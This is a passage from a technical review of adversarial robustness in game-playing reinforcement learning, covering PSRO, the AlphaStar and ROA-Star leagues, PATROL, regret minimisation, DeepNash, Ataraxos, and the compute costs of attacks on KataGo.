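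In large games, PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find responses, and it may miss the best one. Suppose the population contains rock, paper and scissors, and the learner never discovers the well, a fourth move that beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Training appears to be finished because the learner finds nothing that beats an equal mixture of the three, although the well would win an average of a third of a point per game against it. PSRO still has the exploration problem that self-play has in Go, and it protects against the cyclic attack only if one of its learners finds that attack.

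The final agent is also a mixture of policies, so it has to pick one at random before each game. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO at first became less exploitable faster than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but levelled off at a higher exploitability. They attributed this to PSRO randomising only between whole policies, whereas the fictitious-play network can learn the right probabilities for each decision. PSRO did win more against weak fixed opponents. Methods based on double oracle were among those that failed to outperform PPO in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison.

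*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) addresses part of the problem by adding policies that randomise their own actions. In the game with the well, a single policy that chose paper, scissors and well with equal probability would be an equilibrium.

### Rewarding policies for being different

Many versions of PSRO give a new policy a bonus for differing from the existing ones. The difficulty is deciding what counts as different. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, reviewed the main definitions, most of which compare results. If $\mathbf{m}$ lists a new policy's results against each opponent in the population, and the rows of $M$ list the results of the existing policies, one measure is

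$$\min_{\beta \ge 0,\ \sum_j \beta_j = 1} \lVert M^\top \beta - \mathbf{m} \rVert$$

Here $\beta$ gives the weights in a mixture of existing policies. The measure is zero if some mixture already gets the same results as the new policy against every opponent. A second measure covers only the policies that the equilibrium uses, and is higher when they beat different opponents. A third compares how often policies reach each situation and what they do there.

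Two different policies can get the same results against a population. In rock-paper-scissors with well as a fourth move, rock and well both lose to paper and beat scissors. If the population contains only paper and scissors, a measure based on results scores rock and well the same, but only adding well completes the equilibrium. A bonus for new results can also encourage an agent to lose on purpose, because losing in a new way produces new results. Yao and colleagues proved that widening the range of results in a population is neither necessary nor sufficient for making it less exploitable.

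They judge a population $\Pi$ by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability of any mixture $\sigma$ of its policies:

$$\text{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} e(\sigma)$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of all such mixtures and $e(\sigma)$ is the exploitability of the mixture $\sigma$. The population exploitability of paper, scissors and well is 0. That of rock, paper and scissors is 1/9, achieved by playing paper 4/9 of the time, rock 3/9 and scissors 2/9. The equal mixture that PSRO would choose from the same three has an exploitability of 1/3. Adding a policy can never raise population exploitability, but the exploitability of the meta-strategy can rise from one round to the next.

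Yao and colleagues therefore reward a new policy for behaving differently from every mixture of the existing ones. At each step, the learner maximises

$$u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in \mathcal{H}} \text{dist}(\pi, \pi')$$

where $u(\pi, \sigma)$ is its average result against the opponent's meta-strategy, $\mathcal{H}$ contains every mixture of existing policies, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The distance depends on the choices the policies make at each point in the game, so it can distinguish rock from well.

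Deliberate losing is also a problem in cooperative games, where an agent trained to be different may sabotage its own team. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method for learning meaningfully different strategies and compares it with adversarial training and an earlier remedy for self-sabotage.

### Many policies in one network

PSRO normally trains each policy separately, so every new network may have to relearn the basics of the game. Neural population learning (NeuPL) stores the whole population in one network. The network takes the opponent's mixture as an extra input and responds to it, so what it learns about one mixture can help with the others.

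Zhang and colleagues compared NeuPL, ordinary PSRO and Yao and colleagues' diversity bonus on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, giving each method 153.6 million steps. The table shows the final estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs, for four ways of choosing the meta-strategy. Two of these, AlphaRank and replicator dynamics, are borrowed from models of evolution.

| Meta-strategy | PSRO | PSRO with diversity bonus | NeuPL |
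|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.142 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 | 0.170 |

NeuPL scored better than ordinary PSRO in all four cases, and PSRO with the diversity bonus did so in three. NeuPL and PSRO with the diversity bonus each scored better than the other in two cases. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

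Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, scored 0.046. In each round, it uses one network to train responses to several mixtures. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each response, and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. In the game with the well, it would choose well over rock, because the population's exploitability would then be 0 rather than 1/9. When Zhang and colleagues generated the same candidates but picked one at random, performance dropped sharply, which suggests the choice of policy matters more than variety alone.

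These figures describe the best mixture available from the population, which isn't necessarily the one a developer would use. They also depend on how well a learned opponent could exploit the mixtures, because an exact calculation would have required too much computation for this version of Goofspiel.

### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, is the best-known agent trained against dedicated exploiters. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a "league" of twelve agents that keep learning, with frozen copies of them regularly added as opponents. For each of the three races a StarCraft player can choose, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

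| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents, all past players, and extra games against past exploiters and main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions if it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Always |
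| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | With 25% probability |

A reset returns an exploiter to a network that imitates human players, from which it searches for a weakness again. An exploiter only needs to play well against its targets. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

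Prioritised sampling matches main agents more often with past opponents that beat them. If all opponents were sampled equally, a main agent could keep losing to a single exploiter among hundreds of players and still have a high average win rate.

A new exploiter may lose nearly every game and learn little. To prevent this, its opponents can be chosen from past players in proportion to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is its win rate against each player, which favours opponents near its own level. If it wins 10%, 50% and 90% of its games against three past players, it meets them in 21%, 58% and 21% of the games chosen this way. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

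### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's design in shorter runs with one race and one map. The last column of the table gives the league's expected result against other leagues when each side uses its best mixture of players.

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
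| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter produced large gains. These gains are weaker evidence that the agent would resist a new attack, because neither measure tests the finished agent against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. Some of the opponents used to calculate the Elo scores were early league exploiters from a full league, which may have favoured agents that had trained against similar players.

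Another test compared ways of choosing opponents. Most of the benefit of mixing prioritised past opponents into self-play did not show up in Elo, which was 1540 for the mixture and 1519 for pure self-play. The agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions differed much more, averaging about 70% with the mixture and only 46% with pure self-play.

The exploiters also added variety. Among the players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. But much of this variety came from human data. The agents started by imitating human games, and main agents earned rewards for following human build orders (the order in which a player constructs buildings and units). Without any human data, the Elo in the shorter runs fell to 149. So the league's success is not good evidence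 that exploiters starting from random play would find the same strategies.

### AlphaStar against people

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official European server. It played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how vulnerable it was to repeated attempts to exploit it.

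AlphaStar's published games already showed signs of weakness. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point out that Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it was slow to notice these strategies.

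In AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters' results got worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt the system, but concluded that the exploiters were losing the ability to find weaknesses that still existed. A falling win rate fits both explanations, but the Cannon Rush losses suggest that Huang and colleagues were at least partly right.

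The ROA-Star program keeps exploiters like AlphaStar's and adds others that each follow a specific build order until their next reset. Some of the new exploiters start from the latest main agent and refine a build order that already works well for it, to find mistakes in how the main agent controls its units in detail. Others start from the human-imitation network and practise build orders that the main agent has barely explored, to find mistakes in its strategy.

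Huang and colleagues trained several versions of the system for five days, then played their main agents against each other. The rebuilt AlphaStar won only 6% of games against its toughest opponent. Exploiters with randomly chosen build orders raised this to 12%, and the targeted exploiters raised it to 21%. Adding a module that predicts the opponent's strategy brought it to 50%. After ten days of training, the main agents from ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar played every model from both leagues. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any model was 44%, and the rebuilt AlphaStar's was 1%.

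All those opponents already existed. Training a new one for a game this large is difficult, partly because an attacker that always loses learns very little. *VGC-Bench*, which tests agents for competitive Pokémon, addresses this by starting its attackers from a network that imitates human players.

Huang and colleagues instead had three human professionals each play ROA-Star 20 times on one map, and encouraged them to try different ways of finding its weaknesses. The program won 10, 12 and 10 of the games. Its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. Nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently, but 20 games is a short search, and the decline suggests that the players were still making progress. Even so, this is a much better test of robustness than anonymous games against changing opponents.

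### Newer results outside StarCraft

Developers have since used growing populations for other adversarial tasks. *PoolFlip* uses a version of PSRO to build a pool of attackers for its computer-security game. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trains pursuing and evading drones against a growing population of opponents, and chooses opponents according to how often the current policy beats them.

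*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests hardened agents against newly trained exploiters, though in a cooperative setting about sharing a resource fairly rather than a zero-sum game. On its scale, 1 is a fair outcome and 6 means no protection. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, depending on the level of competition. Agents trained against one fixed adversary that always claimed the resource scored between 1.90 and 2.24.

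Training against a population of exploiters helped, but the scores make the agents look somewhat safer than they were. The trained exploiters learned to back off when the agents resisted. When competition was high, an opponent that kept claiming regardless of what the agents did took more than the trained exploiters did.

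## Can training guarantee an unexploitable policy?

In theory, training can produce an unexploitable policy for a two-player zero-sum game, and several algorithms are proven to approach one. But the proofs rely on conditions that large neural networks don't meet, such as storing a separate probability for every action in every state. Two defences with such proofs, PATROL and a method that lets the attacker learn faster, resisted new adversaries in robot games better than self-play did, although the attacks were modest. Related methods have produced very strong poker and Stratego programs. The Stratego programs are considered hard to exploit mainly because of their results against people, since nobody can calculate a best response in a game that large.

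### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose that $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player gains by changing alone, so for every other policy $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$

$$u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \le u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$$

The right-hand inequality means that with $\pi_1^*$, player 1 averages at least the equilibrium result against any opponent. The left-hand inequality means that no other policy can guarantee more, because none does better against $\pi_2^*$. The equilibrium result is therefore the game value $v_1$, and $\pi_1^*$ has zero exploitability. Even with extra training or a full copy of the victim's weights, an adversary cannot push player 1's average below $v_1$.

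The guarantee doesn't promise large wins over weak opponents. It also weakens when the equilibrium is only approximate. If each player could still gain up to $\varepsilon$ by changing alone, the same argument gives

$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge v_1 - 2\varepsilon$$

In an even game that scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, player 1 wins at least 45% of games against any opponent when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Under the formula, it could lose every game when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A developer therefore needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, but attacks by trained adversaries provide only lower limits.

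### Why alternating retraining may never settle

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the obvious way to look for an equilibrium, repeatedly retraining the victim and the adversary against each other, can fail even in matching pennies. In this game, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The victim wins if the coins match, and the adversary wins if they differ. If the victim shows heads with probability $p$ and the adversary with probability $q$, the victim's average result is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. At equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

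Suppose the victim starts with $p = 0.3$, and each player in turn switches to its best response.

| Who retrains | Victim shows heads | Adversary shows heads | Victim's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 30% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Victim | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Adversary | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Victim | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Adversary | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The victim then returns to 100% heads and the cycle repeats. After its first round of retraining, the victim beat the adversary it faced but was more exploitable than before. Guo and colleagues also ran ten rounds in You Shall Not Pass, Pong, StarCraft II and a simple numerical game, and the policies did not settle in any of them.

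Alternating retraining doesn't always cycle back to earlier strategies. The nine-round loop in Go didn't, perhaps because its victims kept learning from games against earlier adversaries, whereas the victim in matching pennies responds only to the latest one.

Smaller steps don't prevent the cycling either, as gradual self-play on rock, paper, scissors showed. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) explains that a small change in one player's strategy can require a very different reply from the other player, who then has to relearn.

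Martin and Sandholm train a function that takes the current strategies as input and outputs a reply to them. The function can reuse replies it has already learned when an old strategy reappears.

### How PATROL searches for an equilibrium

PATROL keeps $K$ pairs of policies, with one policy in each pair for each side of the game. It repeats three steps:

1. For each policy, find the toughest opponent among the $K$ policies on the other side.
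2. Train the policy against that opponent with PPO.
3. Update a neural network that estimates the average result of each pair.

At the end, all the policies play each other, and PATROL keeps the strongest one for each side.

The idea comes from mathematical methods for finding saddle points, where neither of two opposing players can improve. These methods don't simply adjust each player to the other's current choice. They first look for a nearby choice that would hurt the player more (the "perturbation") and adjust to that. For pair $k$, PATROL tries to shrink the gap

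$$E_k = \max_j u_1(\pi_1^j, \pi_2^k) - \min_j u_1(\pi_1^k, \pi_2^j)$$

where $j$ runs over the policies in the population. If it ran over all possible policies instead, $E_k$ would be the pair's NashConv.

Under Guo and colleagues' theorem, training approaches a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the estimated results. The number of games needed to reach a given $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem assumes that results change smoothly with the policies, that the learning rate stays within certain limits and that $K$ is large enough. It gives no estimate of how long training takes.

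### PATROL's results

Guo and colleagues first tested PATROL on seven small games with known solutions. One was matching pennies, and in the others each player chooses a number. PATROL found the known solution in all seven. The other methods, including self-play and fictitious play, each settled on a fixed strategy for at most 5 of the 14 players, two per game.

One solution listed in the PATROL paper is not an equilibrium of the game as printed. Player 1 chooses $x$ between −50 and 50 to minimise $x^3 - 9x^2 - 2y^2x^3$, while player 2 chooses $y$ to maximise it. The listed solution is $x = 6$, $y = 0$, which gives −108. If $y$ stays at 0, player 1 can lower this to −147,500 by switching to $x = -50$. The range may be a misprint. If it isn't, PATROL found only a local equilibrium.

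The larger tests used the four humanoid and ant games, Pong, and StarCraft II, with two pairs of policies. Training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play. PATROL's agents won 76% of StarCraft games against self-play agents when playing one side and 74% when playing the other.

Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against every finished agent, using Gleave and colleagues' attack and the later one that tries to disrupt the victim's actions. Each attack ran for up to 30 million timesteps in the humanoid and ant games, about 7 million in Pong and 1 million in StarCraft.

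On average, the new adversaries won less often against PATROL's agents than against self-play agents, although the difference in ant Sumo was not statistically significant. They also did worse against PATROL's agents than those agents' training opponents did, as expected near an equilibrium. Against agents trained by standard self-play, Gleave and colleagues' attack did better than the original training opponents. The attack could therefore find weaknesses in self-play agents, but it found none in PATROL's agents that their training partners weren't already exploiting.

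Guo and colleagues report that the new adversaries also stopped behaving strangely. Gleave and colleagues had hoped that further retraining would lead to this kind of progress.

Even an exact equilibrium might guarantee the weaker side only a low win rate. One of PATROL's two agents for You Shall Not Pass won just 24% of games against the other. If the pair were at equilibrium, that agent's policy would guarantee winning about a quarter of its games. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the lower limit on the win rate varies by game and that they can't promise any particular rate.

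### Letting the attacker learn faster

A developer who wants to protect one agent doesn't need a full equilibrium, which would make the attacker unexploitable too. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, therefore minimise the victim's worst-case loss alone:

$$\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

Here $V$ is the victim's expected total discounted reward. This one-sided exploitability doesn't subtract the game value, so its lowest possible figure isn't necessarily zero. (The paper also considers attackers who control the opponent only part of the time.)

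In each round, the attacker finds its best response to the current victim, and the victim takes one small step to improve against it. In matching pennies, a victim that starts with $p = 0.3$ faces an adversary that always shows heads. Full retraining against this adversary would move $p$ straight to 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, each small step raises $p$ by only 0.02, because the victim's expected payoff rises by 2 per unit of $p$. After ten steps, $p$ is 0.5. The next step takes it to 0.52, the adversary switches to tails, and the following step returns it to 0.5. The victim then keeps alternating between these two values, and its exploitability never exceeds 0.04.

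Finding a full best response before each small change to the victim is too slow in large games. Liu and colleagues approximate this process with timescale separation, which trains both players at once but gives the attacker a much higher learning rate, so the attacker stays close to a best response while the victim slowly changes. They compared five training methods in rock, paper, scissors, and only the one that combined small victim steps with a full best response brought exploitability close to zero. The others either changed both players at the same pace or let both jump to a best response.

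Their theorem covers policies that store a separate probability for each action in each state. For the version with full best responses, the victim's average exploitability over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t) \le \min_{\pi_\nu} \text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) + \delta$$

once $T$ reaches $1/\delta^2$ times a factor that depends on the game. The same limit holds for the practical version if the attacker's learning rate is proportional to $\delta^4$ and the victim's to $\delta^8$. In both cases, the final policy is a random choice from all those the victim held during training, because the guarantee is about their average.

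Liu and colleagues tested both versions on Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough for them to calculate the victim's exploitability exactly. Full best responses gave the fastest progress and the lowest exploitability. Training with a large enough gap between the learning rates did nearly as well, and training with equal rates did worse.

Another experiment used Robosumo, a set of wrestling games for multi-legged robots. The victims trained for 30 million timesteps, and new PPO adversaries then trained against the frozen victims for 20 million. With a draw counted as half a win, the adversaries scored 0.90 against an undefended victim and 0.50 against a defended one. Robosumo pits robots of the same type against each other, so an unexploitable agent would presumably hold an adversary to 0.50. Agents trained with equal learning rates, self-play or fictitious play were easier to exploit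 than the defended victim.

### What the proofs leave out

PATROL's proof assumes that $K$ is large enough for the population to include the toughest possible opponent, but the experiments used $K = 2$. For example, if both policies on each side of matching pennies always show heads, the gap $E_k$ is zero, even though an opponent who always shows tails would win every game. Guo and colleagues tried one, two and three pairs in You Shall Not Pass and found little difference between two and three, but they compared win rates against a self-play agent, not new adversaries.

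The proof also has a questionable step. It derives an inequality for two successive policies, which are close together, then applies it to the current policy and the equilibrium, which may be far apart. This step would be valid if the victim's result were a concave function of its policy, meaning that a straight line between two points on the function's graph never lies above the graph. But the theorem is supposed to cover games without this property, where training could stop at a local equilibrium, as it may have done in the numerical game above.

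The guarantee also assumes that the network estimates results accurately. Guo and colleagues rely on a theorem that a sufficiently large network can approximate any function, but training may not find the right weights. They also say the guarantee doesn't extend to games in which players take turns, such as Go and poker.

Liu and colleagues' theorem gives a more precise bound on training time, but the bound is enormous. The number of rounds depends on the number of states, which is astronomical in Go. It also depends on a ratio between how often play visits each state and how often games start there. Since every game of Go starts from an empty board, the ratio is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on training time. Even in a small game, the number of rounds the practical version requires grows roughly as $1/\delta^{10}$, where $\delta$ is the error, so halving the error could take about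 a thousand times as many rounds. Liu and colleagues used neural networks in both Kuhn poker and Robosumo, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to either experiment.

Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who tamper with what an agent observes, does or is rewarded for. The computation needed to find the best attack on a fixed agent grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. If the attacker can't alter observations, the best defence can be found efficiently in many cases. These results don't directly cover opponents in a shared game.

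Both defences faced newly trained adversaries, a test most retraining studies did not attempt. The attack on the Robosumo agent also used two-thirds as many timesteps as the defence, which is a lot by the standards of this research; the attacks on KataGo used a small fraction of its training compute. But the adversaries learned by much the same method as the victims' training opponents. Guo and colleagues' comparisons also average four training runs, while a developer worried about the worst case would care more about the adversary's best run. A better training schedule might also have produced stronger attacks, as it did against AlphaZero.

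### Regret minimisation in poker

Poker researchers have had more success by letting both players' strategies keep changing and using the average. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round:

$$R^T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( v_t(a) - \pi_t \cdot v_t \bigr)$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $\pi_t \cdot v_t$ is what the player's policy earned on average. If $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ are the two players' average policies, then

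$$\text{NashConv}(\bar\pi_1, \bar\pi_2) = \frac{R_1^T + R_2^T}{T}$$

because the players' actual results cancel. If both regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the average policies approach an equilibrium.

Regret matching is a simple rule that achieves this. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret for not having always played that action. Suppose the player first throws rock and the opponent throws paper. Paper would have scored one point more and scissors two points more, so the player next picks paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. Under this rule, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so playing four times as many rounds halves the upper bound on NashConv.

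Poker has too many complete plans for an algorithm to track the regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead applies regret matching separately at each information state, and keeping regret low at every state keeps it low for the whole game. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that compressed versions of the method have handled up to $10^{14}$ information states. That is about the size of two-player limit hold'em, so researchers can measure exactly how exploitable the resulting policy is.

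No-limit hold'em is too large for such a table, so programs have to simplify the game or approximate parts of it. Slumbot, for example, uses CFR on a simplified version. The guarantee then applies only to that version, and an opponent can make bets that it leaves out. Lisý and Bowling's attack, which needed little computation, beat Slumbot easily.

Neural networks can replace the table, but they have to reproduce the average of all past policies. Perolat and colleagues point out that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that training a network to imitate the average introduces errors.

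### Regularised learning in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepMind's program DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues presented in 2022, uses a method that steers the latest policy itself towards an equilibrium, so it needs no average. The method adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a technique known as regularisation. Player 1's reward becomes

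$$\tilde r_1 = r_1 - \eta \log \frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\pi_1^{\text{ref}}(a_1)} + \eta \log \frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\pi_2^{\text{ref}}(a_2)}$$

where $r_1$ is the ordinary reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The last term credits player 1 with its opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Each player then shifts probability towards actions that earn more than the player's average. In the modified game, this process settles at a single point instead of cycling. That point becomes the reference policy for the next stage. In small games, the sequence of points provably reaches an equilibrium of the original game. A larger $\eta$ makes each stage more stable but holds the players closer to the reference, so more stages may be needed.

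Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. With $\eta = 0.2$, both players start from a reference policy of showing heads 99.9% of the time. The first stage settles with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeating the calculation gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%.

DeepNash follows the same steps with a neural network, but stops each stage after a fixed number of updates. It also removes unlikely moves and obvious mistakes from the finished policy. The proof doesn't cover these changes. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium. They also say that calculating a best response in Stratego is intractable, so they could not measure DeepNash's exploitability.

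The evidence that DeepNash is hard to exploit is its playing record. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which placed it third among all rated players. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs. It lost 2.1% of its games to one of them, Celsius1.1, mostly when that program risked a high-ranking piece to capture others early. Even an exact equilibrium policy might lose some of those games, because the guarantee covers only average results.

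A high ranking is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, since KataGo was superhuman when adversaries beat it. DeepMind (2022) cited DeepNash's Gravon ranking as a sign of how hard it is to exploit, but a better reason for confidence is that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions and the developers used what he found to improve the program.

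*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a much stronger Stratego program. Early in training, it uses strong regularisation and large updates, which allow rapid progress without cycling. Both shrink as training continues, so the regularisation distorts the final policy less. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos plays out possible moves against these predictions and uses the results to update its policy once more, for that move only. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while DeepMind's earlier effort used computation worth millions.

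Simpler programs use related ideas. The incentive to randomise that helped PPO in Rudolph and colleagues' tests is also a form of regularisation, which pulls the policy towards choosing evenly among its actions. For their Generals.io agent, Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. This resembles the averaging in regret minimisation, but averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies, and they measured playing strength rather than exploitability.

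Ataraxos's most demanding opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He played 20 games over three weeks, with bonuses for wins and draws. Sokota and colleagues told him the program would not adapt to him, and they chose a long series partly so that he could look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

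The series with Niemeijer tested robustness more directly than DeepNash's ranked games did, because Ataraxos played a fixed policy against an expert with time and money to search for a flaw. But 20 games are a tiny search compared with the millions of timesteps an adversary trains for. Sokota and colleagues' main tests in Stratego did not include a trained adversary, though Ataraxos was cheap to train, which suggests that an attack on the same scale would be affordable.

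## How much compute does it take to cover a strategy space?

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to protect a Go program against every strategy that could beat it, but researchers have measured how much individual attacks and defences use. The adversaries that beat KataGo took between 5% and 26% as much compute to train as their victims. In the nine-round loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. In theory, even some simple games require an enormous number of strategies. In practice, the number needed probably depends less on how many positions a game has than on how well the agent generalises from one attack to the next.

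### The price of each attack

Tseng and colleagues report training compute in V100 GPU-days. One V100 GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia released in 2017.

| Victim | Victim's cost | Adversary | Adversary's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 21,681 | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% |
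| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Cyclic | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Cyclic, larger rings | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine-round victim, $v_9$ | 28,296 | $a_9$ | 7,337 | 26% |
| Nine-round victim, $v_9$ | 28,296 | Atari | 1,401 | 5% |
| Nine-round victim, $v_9$ | 28,296 | Stalling | 2,434 | 9% |

Each adversary's compute figure includes the training of the network it started from. The gift and atari adversaries needed little compute partly because they were trained from an early checkpoint that had taken only 164 GPU-days. The figure for $v_9$ includes 21,681 GPU-days for the June 2022 network, 282 for the victim's further training and about 6,330 for the adversaries it trained against.

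The attacks behind these ratios are not equally strong. The gift, atari and stalling adversaries won most of their games at 512 victim visits but did much worse against deeper search. A low ratio can also mean that the developer used a lot of compute to train the victim. Tseng and colleagues' transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train and its adversary took 2,632, more than four times as much, yet the transformer lost most of its games.

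KataGo's costs are estimates, because volunteers' computers produced much of its training data. Tseng and colleagues worked from the number of training examples:

$$C = 6730 + \frac{5451}{760.8}\,(1.25\,D_1 + 1.75\,D_2)$$

The first term is the compute used by an earlier training run, which produced 1,229 million examples. The later stages of that run used 5,451 GPU-days to produce 760.8 million examples. $D_1$ is the number of further examples, in millions, up to a total of 3,211 million, and $D_2$ is the number, also in millions, beyond that total. The multipliers account for KataGo's deeper search in each period.

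The formula reproduces the table's figures for June 2022 and December 2023. But for May 2024 it gives about 38,300 GPU-days instead of 41,511, which would raise the adversary's share from 9% to 10%. Wang and colleagues had earlier estimated that the original adversary used 14% as much compute as KataGo. That share later fell to 10% only because the estimate for KataGo rose, so small differences between these ratios mean little.

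### Counting only the extra cost

The ratios above compare the compute used for each attack with all the compute used to train its victim. A developer deciding whether to harden an existing program would want to know how much additional compute it takes. KataGo's last network before adversarial training had taken 23,099 GPU-days to train, and the nine-round loop began with a network that had taken 21,681. The next table subtracts those amounts from the victims' totals and counts only each adversary's training after its starting checkpoint.

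| Victim | Extra cost of victim | New attack | Extra cost of attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 2,789 | Cyclic | 1,155 | 41% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 10,383 | Gift | 1,697 | 16% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 10,383 | Cyclic | 1,098 | 11% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 18,412 | Cyclic, larger rings | 293 | 2% |
| $v_9$ | 6,615 | $a_9$ | 1,005 | 15% |
| $v_9$ | 6,615 | Atari | 1,237 | 19% |
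| $v_9$ | 6,615 | Stalling | 211 | 3% |

The 2% figure is for an attacker who already has the May 2023 adversary. It would be 8% for an attacker starting from the original 2022 adversary, and 20% for one starting from nothing.

KataGo's extra GPU-days also went mostly into ordinary self-play, since only a few tenths of a percent of its games began from adversarial positions. If the share was 0.3% and those games took as much compute as any others, the defence accounts for only about 55 of the 18,412 GPU-days. By that estimate, the attack, at 293 GPU-days, used about five times as much compute as the defence. But the estimate excludes the human work of choosing positions and the compute that went into the adversaries that had revealed the weakness.

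The loop's compute figures are easier to interpret, because all of its extra compute went into making the victim more robust. An attacker starting from nothing could train the atari adversary with 21% of that compute. But the full compute for $a_9$ is slightly more than the whole defence used, because it includes the 6,330 GPU-days used to train earlier adversaries, which are also counted in the defence's total.

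### Why finding attacks is the bottleneck

Over nine rounds, the loop used 282 GPU-days to train victims and 5,114 to train adversaries. The ratio of adversary to victim compute varied widely, from about 4 in the first round to 150 in the fourth, when training took 8 GPU-days for the victim and 1,195 for the adversary. Tseng and colleagues think a better curriculum would have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round. They had already reduced the figure for the first adversary from 703 GPU-days to 238 to correct for an inefficient setting.

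A million training steps took roughly the same compute for victims (1.1 GPU-days) as for adversaries (1.4). Adversaries used more compute overall mainly because they needed 14 times as many steps. A victim steadily gets games that expose its mistake, while an adversary first has to find a plan that works.

An average round took about 600 GPU-days, of which training the victim took only 31, or about 5%. Halving the compute used to find attacks would have allowed nearly twice as many rounds with the same total compute, which is why Tseng and colleagues call for more efficient attack algorithms.

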